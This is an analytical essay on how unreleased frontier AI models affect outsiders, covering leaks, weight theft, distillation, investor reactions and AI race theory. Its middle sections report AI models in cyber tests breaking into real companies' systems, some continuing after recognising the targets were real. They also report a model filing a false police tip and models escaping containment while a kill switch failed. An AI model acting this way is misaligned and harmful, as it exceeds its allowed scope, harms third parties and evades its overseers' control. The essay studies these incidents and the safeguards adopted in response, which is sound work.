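| Action by the model | Damage, such as a stolen password or a false report | Some of it: people can change a password but can't recall copied data |

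The draft blog post that leaked in March 2026 revealed that Mythos existed but did not give anyone access to the model. A leak about how a company builds its models can matter more, because a rival can use the information to build its own model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, calls this capability reconstruction. Its example is a former Google employee whom the US Justice Department charged with economic espionage. He allegedly took details of the hardware and software in the data centres where Google trains its AI.

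### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

A handful of people in a private online forum began using Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it. The group had been using the model regularly for two weeks when Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported the access on 21 April. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* on 23 April that the group reportedly still had access.

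The group that reportedly gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model met in a Discord channel devoted to finding out about unreleased AI models. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, an employee of one of Anthropic's contractors seems to have helped them get in. They showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's environment, and said it had no evidence that the access went beyond that environment or affected its core systems. It does not appear to have published its findings.

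There is no known harm. The group reportedly carried out no cyberattacks and used the model for "building simple websites", according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic's Mythos before CISA did*. (CISA, the US agency that protects critical computer systems, had no access to Mythos at the time.) But a demonstration can prove that people have access without proving what else they did with it, so the claim that the group did no harm rests largely on its own word. One member also claimed to have access to other unreleased Anthropic models, but Anthropic's statement mentioned only Mythos.

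David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Fortune that the leak "was bound to happen", since thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. The arithmetic supports this. If 3,000 people can use a model and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting in someone unauthorized, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. Lindner also said that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had access. This claim is much weaker. The group apparently had help from an insider, and a spy agency could recruit one too, but the incident is not evidence that any agency did.

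The group used Mythos but, as far as anyone has reported, did not obtain its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access.

### Why a stored model is a risk

In January 2025 the evaluators at METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that a company can endanger the public merely by keeping a powerful model in storage. They criticised safety policies that centred on tests before public release. Such tests make sense if most of the danger comes from customers, but they come too late to prevent thieves from stealing the model, staff from misusing it, or the model from pursuing goals that nobody intended, possibly even during training.

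The argument about storage depends on what a company can reverse. If customers misuse a model, the company can withdraw it, and if internal use goes wrong, staff can stop using it. But when a company stops training a model, the weights still exist and somebody may steal them. Deleting the weights would remove the risk if nobody had already copied them, but few companies would willingly destroy something so expensive.

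If, for example, thieves had a 1% chance of success each month, the chance of a theft within a year would be 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%. A stolen model would be worth less later in that year, because other companies would have released models of similar strength. Unreleased models are only a few months ahead of released ones, so a thief gains most by stealing a model soon after training. Some of the danger remains even after competitors catch up, because the company can't monitor the people who use a stolen copy or refuse their requests, as it can with its public models.

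Meta's LLaMA is the standard example of leaked model weights. In February 2023 Meta announced the model and offered its weights to approved researchers. About a week later someone posted them on the forum 4chan for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them, and hobbyists were soon running the smaller versions on laptops. LLaMA was weak by today's standards, and the leak caused no known catastrophe. Its lasting effect was probably to speed up hobbyist and academic work on open models by a few months, since Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download that July.

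The leak was easy because Meta had sent the weights to outsiders. Anthropic's partners can use Mythos without receiving its weights, so a thief has to get into the machines that hold them. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, studied that problem in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). They described 38 ways of attacking and set out five levels of security, according to the attackers that each level should stop:

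1. amateurs;
2. professional hackers who take opportunities as they find them;
3. criminal gangs and insiders;
4. routine operations by the most capable states;
5. those states' top-priority operations.

The RAND team thought that no company could yet reach the fifth level, and that doing so would take help from governments.

Anthropic raised its security standard in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4. It said in the announcement, which thezvi quotes in *Claude 4 You*, that the new measures would make weights harder to steal. One of them limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief who can move a megabyte a second needs about twelve days to copy it. At a tenth of that speed, the theft takes nearly four months, which gives the company many chances to notice. Anthropic did not promise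 that the 2025 version of the standard would stop a state that singles out the company, so roughly the top two of RAND's levels are left uncovered.

AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) reports that researchers at the firm Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than half a day. They reached some sales, personnel and IT data, including Slack messages. Anthropic said that its monitoring had caught some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it closed the access the same day, and that nobody had reached source code or weights. If the researchers didn't try to reach the weights, this doesn't show that the weights were secure. Staff messages are likely to contain information about unreleased models, so a break-in that doesn't reach the weights can still shorten the company's lead.

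METR wanted companies to secure their weights before developing anything more powerful. Anthropic has taken at least one step toward this, when it delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. METR also wanted companies to disclose more about their unreleased models, but conceded that secrecy gives some protection. When a company announces its strongest model, thieves learn what to look for.

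### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can acquire much of a model's ability without breaking into its developer's systems. In distillation, the rival sends the model many questions and trains a weaker model to imitate the answers. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University generated 52,000 examples with one of OpenAI's models and trained the smallest LLaMA model on them, for less than $600 in total. The resulting model, Alpaca, followed instructions in much the same style as OpenAI's model, though it was far from an equal copy.

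Distillation can also happen on an industrial scale. In 2025 OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used automated queries to distil its models. Hurel and colleagues count this as model theft, but note that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of abusing a service it could access, not of breaking in.

The method needs a model's answers, so the threat grows with the number of people who can ask it questions. Anyone can pay to question a public model, though the company may spot and block suspicious accounts. If access is restricted, the company knows its customers and can limit how much each one asks, but a dishonest partner or an intruder could still collect answers. The Discord group could in principle have done so for two weeks. If only staff can use a model, an outsider can collect only what the company publishes, and a few published proofs are far too little to train a general imitation.

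Some of the model's ability may still get out indirectly. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview to generate data. If a company trains a public model on data from a withheld one, rivals who distil the public model also pick up some of what the withheld model contributed. How much they gain is unknown, but it must be less than they would get by questioning the withheld model directly.

### Models that attacked real companies during tests

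On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. It found six runs in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations, and reported them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

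The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model tries to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests had left a connection open. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed.

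| Model | What it did to outsiders | What it did about signs that they were real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third-party systems | Attacked after it could not abort the task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of company data | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security firm's database | Kept reasoning that it was in a simulation |
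| Internal research model | Broke into one company's web application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The internal research model is the clearest case of an undeployed model directly harming outsiders. Anthropic rated it about equal to Mythos 5 and had no plans to release it, so the company it attacked would never have encountered it as a product. The harm did not depend on anyone knowing about the model.

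In July Anthropic put most of the blame on operations. The instructions had described the environment as a simulation without internet access, so Anthropic thought the models had assumed that the real systems they reached were part of the exercise. By September it had concluded that two faults in the models also mattered. They interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they kept pursuing the task when it could cause harm. Anthropic tested this by rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence became unambiguous. In similar reruns, the internal model continued the attack on most attempts, which suggests that its original decision to stop may have been luck.

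In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The improvement is encouraging, though the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

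In both sets of tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on public models, because evaluators wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5's safeguards would have blocked the three incidents it reported in July. Without these safeguards, a model can be more dangerous to outsiders just before release than after it.

Still, little of the damage depended on a particular model. Four models caused trouble in exercises built by the same firm, and the three incidents from July involved fairly basic attacks. If Anthropic had never trained the internal research model, it would probably have put another model through the same exercise, with some chance of a similar result. The open connection and Anthropic's general approach to training explain more of the damage than the existence of any one model.

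Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic later resumed most of the paused work with new safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes better containment and monitoring, as well as new practices for outside evaluators. These evaluators must now meet requirements before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

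### Unintended actions on real websites

In October Anthropic disclosed a milder set of cases. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude running commands on someone else's server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, accessing data without the required permission or payment, and getting around limits on its own web-reading tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. It judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins it had reported earlier.

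One case drew far more attention than the rest. On 18 July Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model submitted a form saying that it might have information about a killing. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip marked as spam, and that nobody had forwarded it to them. They did not know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. A false tip that reaches detectives could waste their time or direct suspicion at an innocent person.

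The false tip came from Anthropic's internal testing of Haiku 4.5, which had been on public sale since 2025, and any customer could have set it a similar task. The case is still relevant here because companies test unreleased models in much the same way, and those models are better at getting past obstacles. Anthropic said it would change its training to make such behaviour less likely. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

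### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI paused some work in August after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 20 September, an internal research model gained limited internet access from a training environment that was supposed to prevent it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the kill switch also failed. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

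On 23 October OpenAI said that its frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, adds that the company's strongest models now continually test the containment, and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must pass a review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before it is released. OpenAI also now writes safety cases, evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough for its next use.

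In this case, an unreleased model slowed down its own developer by eleven days. That is short compared with the roughly two months of progress between OpenAI's unreleased model and its best public one. The new restrictions probably matter more, since they apply to every model OpenAI trains from now on. OpenAI might have introduced some of them anyway, because it had been under pressure over containment since July.

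### Thefts that nobody has noticed

The known incidents did little lasting damage, even though the developers describe the models involved as dangerous. Strangers built websites with Mythos, a few companies lost login details and data, and a false tip went into a spam folder. There is no public report of anyone stealing the weights of a model that a leading company was withholding from release.

How much comfort to take from that depends on how likely such a theft would be to come to light. Let P be the chance, before looking at the record, that somebody has stolen a given model, and let d be the chance that the public would have heard about it. If there has been no report, the chance of a theft is

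P(1 − d) / (1 − Pd).

With an illustrative P of 10%, the absence of any reports of a theft lowers the figure to about 1% if the public would hear about nine thefts in ten. If the public would hear about only two in ten, the absence of reports lowers it only slightly, to just over 8%.

Several of the 2026 incidents suggest that d is low. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January break-in, and it began looking for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed its own. Of the three organisations in Anthropic's July report, the two it managed to contact had noticed nothing. These cases were also easy to detect, because Anthropic had full transcripts of its models' actions and the models, unlike a competent thief, did not try to hide them. Companies may also keep quiet about thefts they discover, and Hurel and colleagues found no comprehensive system for reporting such incidents publicly.

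However, weights are large, so a thief would have to move a great deal of data unnoticed, and companies watch the machines that hold weights more closely than they watched these tests. Some thefts would also show up later. A company that stole a model and sold access to it would have to explain a sudden jump in quality, and customers might recognise the model's habits. But a spy agency that ran its copy on its own computers, to look for flaws in other countries' software, would face neither problem.

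## Investors and customers who react to news of an unreleased model

Investors and customers can react to an unreleased model only after they hear about it, so it affects them through their beliefs. Share prices are a good place to look for such effects because they are public and traders respond to news within minutes. The exposure of Anthropic's draft documents on 26 March 2026 comes close to a natural experiment, because the public learned about Mythos by accident when hardly anyone outside Anthropic could use it.

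### What investors learned

The software behind Anthropic's blog made uploaded files public unless someone changed a setting. This exposed close to 3,000 unpublished files, many of them discarded images and logos, including the draft announcement of Mythos. Anthropic wrote in the draft that it had finished training the model, that it belonged to a new tier above the Opus models, and that it was "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Anthropic expected a wave of models that could exploit software flaws much faster than defenders could respond.

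Anthropic confirmed the model to Nolan and described it as a step change with "meaningful advances in reasoning, coding, and cybersecurity", but did not repeat the claim that Mythos was far ahead of every other model at hacking. Investors' only source for that claim, which concerned the model's most alarming ability, was Anthropic's unfinished marketing copy.

Fortune published the story at 10:27 pm in New York, after the stock market closed, so Friday 27 March was the first full day of trading on the news. Accounts of that day differ mainly because prices moved so much during it. Wallstreetcn's *AI "Backfiring" on Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike fell more than 7.8% in early trading and Tenable more than 13%. Both recovered some of the loss by the afternoon. The table gives the best available figures for the whole day.

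| Share or fund | Fall on 27 March |
|---|---|
| Global X Cybersecurity fund | 4.5% |
| Cloudflare | 3.4% |
| CrowdStrike | 5.7% |
| Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler | 5% to 6% |
| Okta, Netskope | over 7% |
| Tenable | about 9% |
| S&P 500 (the wider US market) | 1.7% |

The CrowdStrike figure comes from daily prices in Options Analysis Suite's *CRWD Options History* (2026), and the S&P 500 figure comes from the Associated Press's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 3/27/2026* (2026). VPN Central's *Cybersecurity stocks slide after report* repeats Bloomberg's numbers for the fund and Cloudflare. The figures for Okta, Netskope and Tenable are less exact and come from CNBC, as reported by the news site NCT.

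### Separating the news from the market

Economists use an event study to estimate how much a piece of news moved a share. They first look at an earlier period to see how the share usually moves with the market. Its beta is the percentage by which it tends to move when the market moves 1%. The abnormal return is whatever the market's movement doesn't predict:

abnormal return = actual return − beta × market return.

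Suppose a share with a beta of 1.2 falls 6% on a day when the market falls 1%. Its beta implies a fall of 1.2%, so the abnormal return is −6% + 1.2% = −4.8%. A full study also subtracts the share's average daily drift, which is close to zero.

The market fell 1.7% on 27 March, which leaves less of the two declines to explain. With the same assumed beta, CrowdStrike's abnormal return was about −3.7% and the Global X fund's about −2.5%. CapEdge's *CrowdStrike Holdings, Inc. Share Price* gives CrowdStrike a beta of 1.07, which would change its abnormal return only slightly, to −3.9%.

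Whether an abnormal return is unusual depends on how much the share normally moves. CrowdStrike's volatility over the 20 trading days before the leak was 46.3% a year, or about 2.9% a day (46.3 divided by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year). Its abnormal fall was therefore only about 1.3 times a typical daily movement. If returns followed a bell curve, an abnormal return at least that large, up or down, would occur about one day in five. CrowdStrike had also fallen by about 5% on both 20 and 24 March, before Fortune's story. Its share price alone therefore doesn't rule out the possibility that the leak had no effect.

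The fund is less volatile than any one company's shares, so its 2.5 points may be stronger evidence. But adjusting for beta removes only the effect of the overall market, and software companies fell more than most that day. Reuters' *US stocks hit lowest close in over six months* (2026) attributes the general fall largely to the war with Iran, and reports that an index of software shares dropped to its lowest level in almost a year. Mythos could have caused some of the drop in software shares, but surely not all of it.

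The best evidence that the leak mattered is that Tenable's shares fell further than those of companies with broader businesses. Tenable helps customers find vulnerabilities in their systems, the work that a model like Mythos most obviously threatens. The news probably pushed share prices down that Friday, by a few percentage points at most for the sector as a whole.

### Whether investors were reacting to Mythos

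Cybersecurity shares had already fallen on Anthropic news a month earlier. At 1 pm on 20 February, the company announced Claude Code Security, a tool that scans software for vulnerabilities. The shares began to drop within minutes, according to Benzinga's *Cybersecurity Stocks Are Cratering On AI Threat* (2026), and CrowdStrike lost nearly 17% in four days. According to a report on the trading platform Webull, the Global X fund ended the first day nearly 5% lower, a slightly larger loss than after the Mythos leak. Claude Code Security was already available to some business customers.

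The February case is also easier to interpret because the fall began right after an announcement made during trading hours. It suggests that investors had a general fear of AI companies moving into security, and that any striking news from Anthropic could trigger that fear. Without Mythos, another product might have had much the same effect a few weeks later.

The German bank Berenberg thought investors had overreacted. In a note quoted by Sharecast News (2026), its analysts expected "incremental advances" from the new model and said that helping developers write secure code made up only about 1.2% of the cybersecurity market. Companies would still need firewalls and similar products, which protect systems while they run. If a segment's share of the industry's value matches its share of sales, wiping out this one would justify a fall of 1.2%, about half the fund's abnormal loss.

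Berenberg seems to have been wrong about the model, since the hacking skill that Anthropic reported in April is hard to call incremental. But its doubts about the sell-off held up. CrowdStrike's shares were back above their pre-leak price on 1 April, three trading days after the fall. Based on the 253.6 million shares that CapEdge lists, the company lost and regained about $5.7 billion in market value.

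Part of this recovery came from a rise in the wider market. Privette (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Do Cyber Stocks Listen?*, reports that the S&P 500 was down 4.8% for the year at the end of March, which was slightly above its level before the leak. CrowdStrike was still 0.6% below its pre-leak price that day. Adjusted for the market, its loss had shrunk to between one and two percentage points, far too small to distinguish from chance over three days.

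### What happened when Anthropic announced the model

Investors had more news to react to on 7 April, when Anthropic described the model's abilities and named CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks among its Glasswing partners. CrowdStrike rose 5.8% that day. Two days later it fell 7.4%, although the wider market rose, and CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* attributes that fall to the announcement. Zscaler, which is not among the launch partners CRN lists, lost 11.4%.

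CrowdStrike's share price fall on 9 April was about 2.4 times a typical daily movement, so it is better evidence of a real reaction than the fall after the leak. But the size of the fall over the whole episode depends almost entirely on the end date chosen. The changes below use Options Analysis Suite's prices and are not adjusted for movements in the wider market.

| Measured from 6 April to | Change in CrowdStrike's price |
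|---|---|
| 7 April | +5.8% |
| 8 April | +6.7% |
| 9 April | −1.1% |
| 10 April | −5.2% |
| 13 April | +0.4% |
| 21 April | +12.4% |

Mythos could appear to have helped CrowdStrike's share price if the measurement period ended on 8 April, or to have hurt it if the period ended on 10 April, so researchers are supposed to choose the period before they see the prices. A longer period gives investors more time to think, but it also lets in unrelated news. On 13 April, for example, an analyst's upgrade helped CrowdStrike, according to Webull's *Cybersecurity Stocks Rebound After Selloff, But Losses Persist Across The Sector*.

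Over the rest of the year, investors came to nearly the opposite view. Privette tracks a basket of 13 large cybersecurity companies, starting with an equal number of shares in each. The basket was down 25.6% for the year at its April low. By 2 November it had more than doubled from that low and was up 64.4% for the year, compared with 10% for the S&P 500. Privette's explanation is that finding a flaw is only part of the job, and perhaps now the easiest part, because a company still has to approve a fix, install it everywhere and check that it works. AI also produces more software that needs protection.

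The rally was uneven, with CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks contributing 47.4 percentage points of it. Privette warns that the timing of AI announcements doesn't prove they caused the price changes. Still, by September alarming AI news could push cybersecurity shares up. *The AI Safety Trade Has a Long Side* (Griffith, 2026) describes them rising 3% to 6% before the market opened on 14 September, as warnings about AI safety drove chip shares down.

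So the news that AI was becoming dangerous lowered these share prices in March and raised them in September. The prices reflected how investors expected dangerous AI to affect security companies' profits, and are weak evidence of how strong a particular model was. A three-day fall has few consequences for anyone who doesn't trade. A longer one can make it harder for a company to raise money or pay its staff in shares, but the long fall of early 2026 had begun well before anyone outside Anthropic's circle knew about Mythos.

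### Customers who wait for the next product

Customers may react to an unreleased product by putting off a purchase. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) models customers who arrive one after another to choose between an old technology and a new one that doesn't work with it. Each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. If nobody knows the new one is coming, early customers choose the old one, and each purchase gives later customers more reason to do the same. After an early announcement, some customers wait instead, which can be enough for the new technology to win. This can happen even when customers as a group would have been better off without the switch, because owners of the old technology are left with something fewer people use.

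For AI models this effect is probably weaker, because a customer can often change models without much trouble. Suppose a customer can sign a contract for L months now, at a net benefit of v a month, or wait T months for a better model worth V a month. Over the same L months, waiting is better only if V(L − T) > vL, or

V / v > L / (L − T).

Mythos leaked about two and a half months before Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Even a customer who knew that release date when considering a twelve-month contract in March should have waited only if the new model was worth at least 26% more a month than an existing one (12 / 9.5 ≈ 1.26). A customer who could cancel at any time had no reason to wait, because they could use an existing model until the new one arrived.

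In cybersecurity, news of Mythos seems to have made customers buy sooner. According to Reuters' *CrowdStrike shares fall as ‘Mythos moment’ fails to cheer investors* (2026), Anthropic's announcement had lifted demand for security software by June. Although Mythos was not for sale to them, customers could buy protection against attackers who might soon have a similar model. Some of this demand was based on more than belief, since Glasswing partners had by then been using the model for almost two months. CrowdStrike's shares still fell 7% because investors had hoped for even better forecasts.

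Anthropic also uses unreleased models to win customers. The exposed files included plans for a two-day retreat at an English manor, where the heads of European companies could try unreleased Claude capabilities. Such a demonstration gives potential customers a reason to sign with Anthropic even if a competitor's current product is better.

### Announcements that are false

A company thinking of entering a market may also hesitate if it expects a stronger product to arrive. In *Truth or Consequences*, Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001) argued that some firms deliberately use "vaporware", software that is announced and then delivered very late or never, to keep competitors out. They found that data on software announcements and delays fitted this account.

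A false announcement works because outsiders can't immediately distinguish it from a true one. Suppose a start-up would earn $30 million if the announced product never appeared and lose $10 million if it did. If q is the chance that the announcement is true, the start-up should stay out of the market when 10q > 30(1 − q), or q is above 75%. A company that nearly always delivers could therefore bluff successfully once or twice. Each missed date lowers q, and eventually its announcements no longer deter anyone.

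Anthropic made its April announcement unusually easy to check by giving the model to outside companies that could have contradicted its claims. When only a developer's own staff can use a model, outsiders have to take more of the developer's claims on trust. The developer can earn some of that trust by publishing results that outsiders can check, such as Anthropic's proofs and its attack on HAWK.

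### Safe Superintelligence

Investors sometimes invest in an AI company without knowing of any model it has made. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with two partners in June 2024. They said the company would sell nothing until it had built its first product, a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. The company raised $1 billion that September at a reported valuation of $5 billion, and another $2 billion in April 2025 at a reported $32 billion, still without having shown the public a model.

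Investors could justify such a price without thinking that the company already had a powerful model, or even that it would probably succeed, because a 2% chance of building a company worth $1.6 trillion is worth $32 billion on average. They were mostly paying for Sutskever's record and the team he could attract. When co-founder Daniel Gross left for Meta in mid-2025, Sutskever took over as chief executive and said that the company had the computing power and the people to carry on.

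The money paid for chips and for researchers who would otherwise have worked elsewhere, and none of this required a model that outsiders had heard of. But in November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that his company might release something earlier than planned, partly because people find it hard to imagine very powerful AI until they see it.

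## How an unreleased model speeds up or slows down competitors

News of an unreleased model can change what other AI developers build. It may speed them up by showing that something is possible, or lead them to test less carefully. But withholding the model slows them down, because they can't train their own models on its answers. The net effect on their speed depends on what the news contains and what they were already doing.

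### What competitors learn

A competitor may learn that a capability is possible, roughly how another company reached it, or how far behind it is.

Learning that something is possible matters most to a developer that doubted it. Suppose a lab could spend $400 million trying to build a model that finds software flaws better than human experts, and success would be worth $1 billion. The lab thinks there is a 30% chance that current methods can produce such a model, and a 60% chance that its own team would succeed if they can. Its overall chance of success is 18%, so the expected return is $180 million and the lab doesn't start the project. Then a competitor announces such a model. The lab's chance of success rises to 60% and the expected return to $600 million, so it starts work. If the lab had put the chance that current methods suffice at 90% from the start, the expected return would already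 have been $540 million, and it would have started the project without the news.

Even a short announcement can reveal something about how a model was developed. According to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of Chinese reactions translated in April 2026, Anthropic said that some of Mythos's hacking skills came from general improvements rather than deliberate training. A competitor could conclude that it needed no special hacking programme and should keep improving its models' coding and reasoning. In late March, Anthropic had also accidentally published over 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its coding tool. A security researcher quoted in one of the Chinese articles thought the leak would help adversaries catch up sooner. However, the code showed how Anthropic builds a tool around its models, which is of limited help to someone trying to train a model like Mythos.

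Competitors can use an unreleased model's published benchmark scores to see how far behind they are. The Chinese technology commentator Cyber Zen Heart observed that Anthropic wouldn't let people use its strongest model but told them exactly how strong it was. A developer that sees the scores may speed up, give up on competing in the same market, or find that it is closer than it thought.

### GPT-2

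On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, and said it would not release the full version because people might use it to mass-produce misleading text. It published a much smaller version and a paper describing the model's design and training data. It released larger versions in May and August, then the full model on 5 November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

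Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, released a copy of OpenAI's model, at the same size, for anyone to download on 22 August. This was 189 days after OpenAI announced the original and 75 days before OpenAI released it. To build the copy, they followed OpenAI's paper, gathered web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

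Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had said in June that he too had built a copy of GPT-2. He decided not to release it after talking to OpenAI, and it later turned out to be much weaker than OpenAI's model. A copy with the right number of weights can still perform worse, and its maker may not notice without access to the original.

People learned from OpenAI's announcement that the model worked and from its paper how to build one, and they could use the smaller versions to measure their progress. Withholding the weights therefore delayed determined imitators by about six months. The paper probably helped them more than the unreleased model did, since the published method and the small models alone would have been enough to start the same work.

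Anthropic gave competitors much less help with Mythos in 2026 than OpenAI had given with GPT-2 in 2019. It did not publish how to train Mythos, and replicating the model would have taken far more than the roughly $50,000 of computing that two graduates used to replicate GPT-2. The companies that could afford to copy Mythos already knew how to train large models and were trying to build better ones.

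### A simple model of the race

A developer that fears losing may take fewer precautions as well as change its pace. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0, meaning no precautions, and 1, meaning complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s, where s is the winner's own safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

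A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the two teams. If e is 0, the team does not care which of them wins, and if e is 1, it considers the other team's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let D be the leader's capability minus the follower's. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − D. Overtaking is therefore worth at most s − D to the follower. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), because the leader's AI works with probability s. The follower has no reason to overtake if

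s − D ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses

s = min(1, D/e).

Armstrong and colleagues give the same result for teams with public information. With an enmity of e = 1 and a lead of D = 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Doubling the lead to 0.6 raises the leader's safety to 0.6 and lowers the chance of disaster to 40%. Halving the enmity to 0.5 while keeping the lead at 0.3 has the same effect. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.6, the lead is more than enough for complete safety.

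A company well ahead of its rivals has time to test a model for months before using or releasing it. If it then learns that a rival has an unreleased model almost as good as its own, its lead (D) shrinks, and so does the time it can spend on testing, even if the rival never releases that model.

### When information makes a race more dangerous

The paper's most surprising result is that teams may be safer if they know less about capability. Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know no one's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. A large μ means that capability matters more than cutting corners. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams.

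| Enmity and range of capability | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the top row, teams that know neither capability choose a safety level of 0.5. When both capabilities are public, the winner's safety equals its lead, which averages only a third. Teams that know they are almost level take almost no precautions, and the extra safety in lopsided races doesn't make up for this.

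The bottom row is an exception, because further information does not always add danger. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, regardless of how capable its competitor is. When capabilities are public, the winner takes risks only if its competitor is close in capability. When enmity is low, even a modest lead is enough for the winner to take good precautions, so teams that already know their own capability may do better to share it.

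These results depend on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager study the role of uncertainty in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. A small change to the model above shows why uncertainty could matter so much. Suppose luck plays a part, so that a team has a 50% chance of winning when the scores are level and gains one percentage point for every 0.01 by which its score is ahead. With e = 1, a team's expected payoff is its safety level times its chance of winning:

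leader: s₁(0.5 + D − s₁ + s₂)
follower: s₂(0.5 − D − s₂ + s₁).

If each team chooses the best reply to the other, the leader's safety is s₁ = 0.5 + D/3 and the follower's is s₂ = 0.5 − D/3. For D = 0.3, these are 0.6 and 0.4, and the leader wins 60% of the time. The chance of disaster is 48%, compared with 70% in the version without luck. If the teams did not know which of them was ahead, both would choose 0.5 and the chance of disaster would be 50%, so knowing who is ahead makes the race slightly safer in this case.

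Luck makes the race safer because a small cut in safety no longer decides who wins, which matters most when the teams are evenly matched. AI development involves a good deal of luck, since nobody knows in advance which training run will turn out well. This is a reason to doubt that publishing a benchmark score necessarily makes developers more reckless, though the original result remains a warning for races in which a tiny lead decides the winner.

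*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental evidence that falling behind leads people to develop AI less safely. This fits the model's prediction for followers, who have the most to gain from cutting corners, but an idealised game can't establish how a company with lawyers, customers and safety staff would behave.

The real race also doesn't have a single finish line. Anthropic had Mythos in March 2026, and by September both Anthropic and its competitors were working on stronger models. A company that loses one round can win the next, so it has less reason to take extreme risks than a team in the theoretical model. That changes only if developers think the next AI model could let its developer win the race permanently, for instance by automating AI research.

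### Racing towards a shared catastrophe

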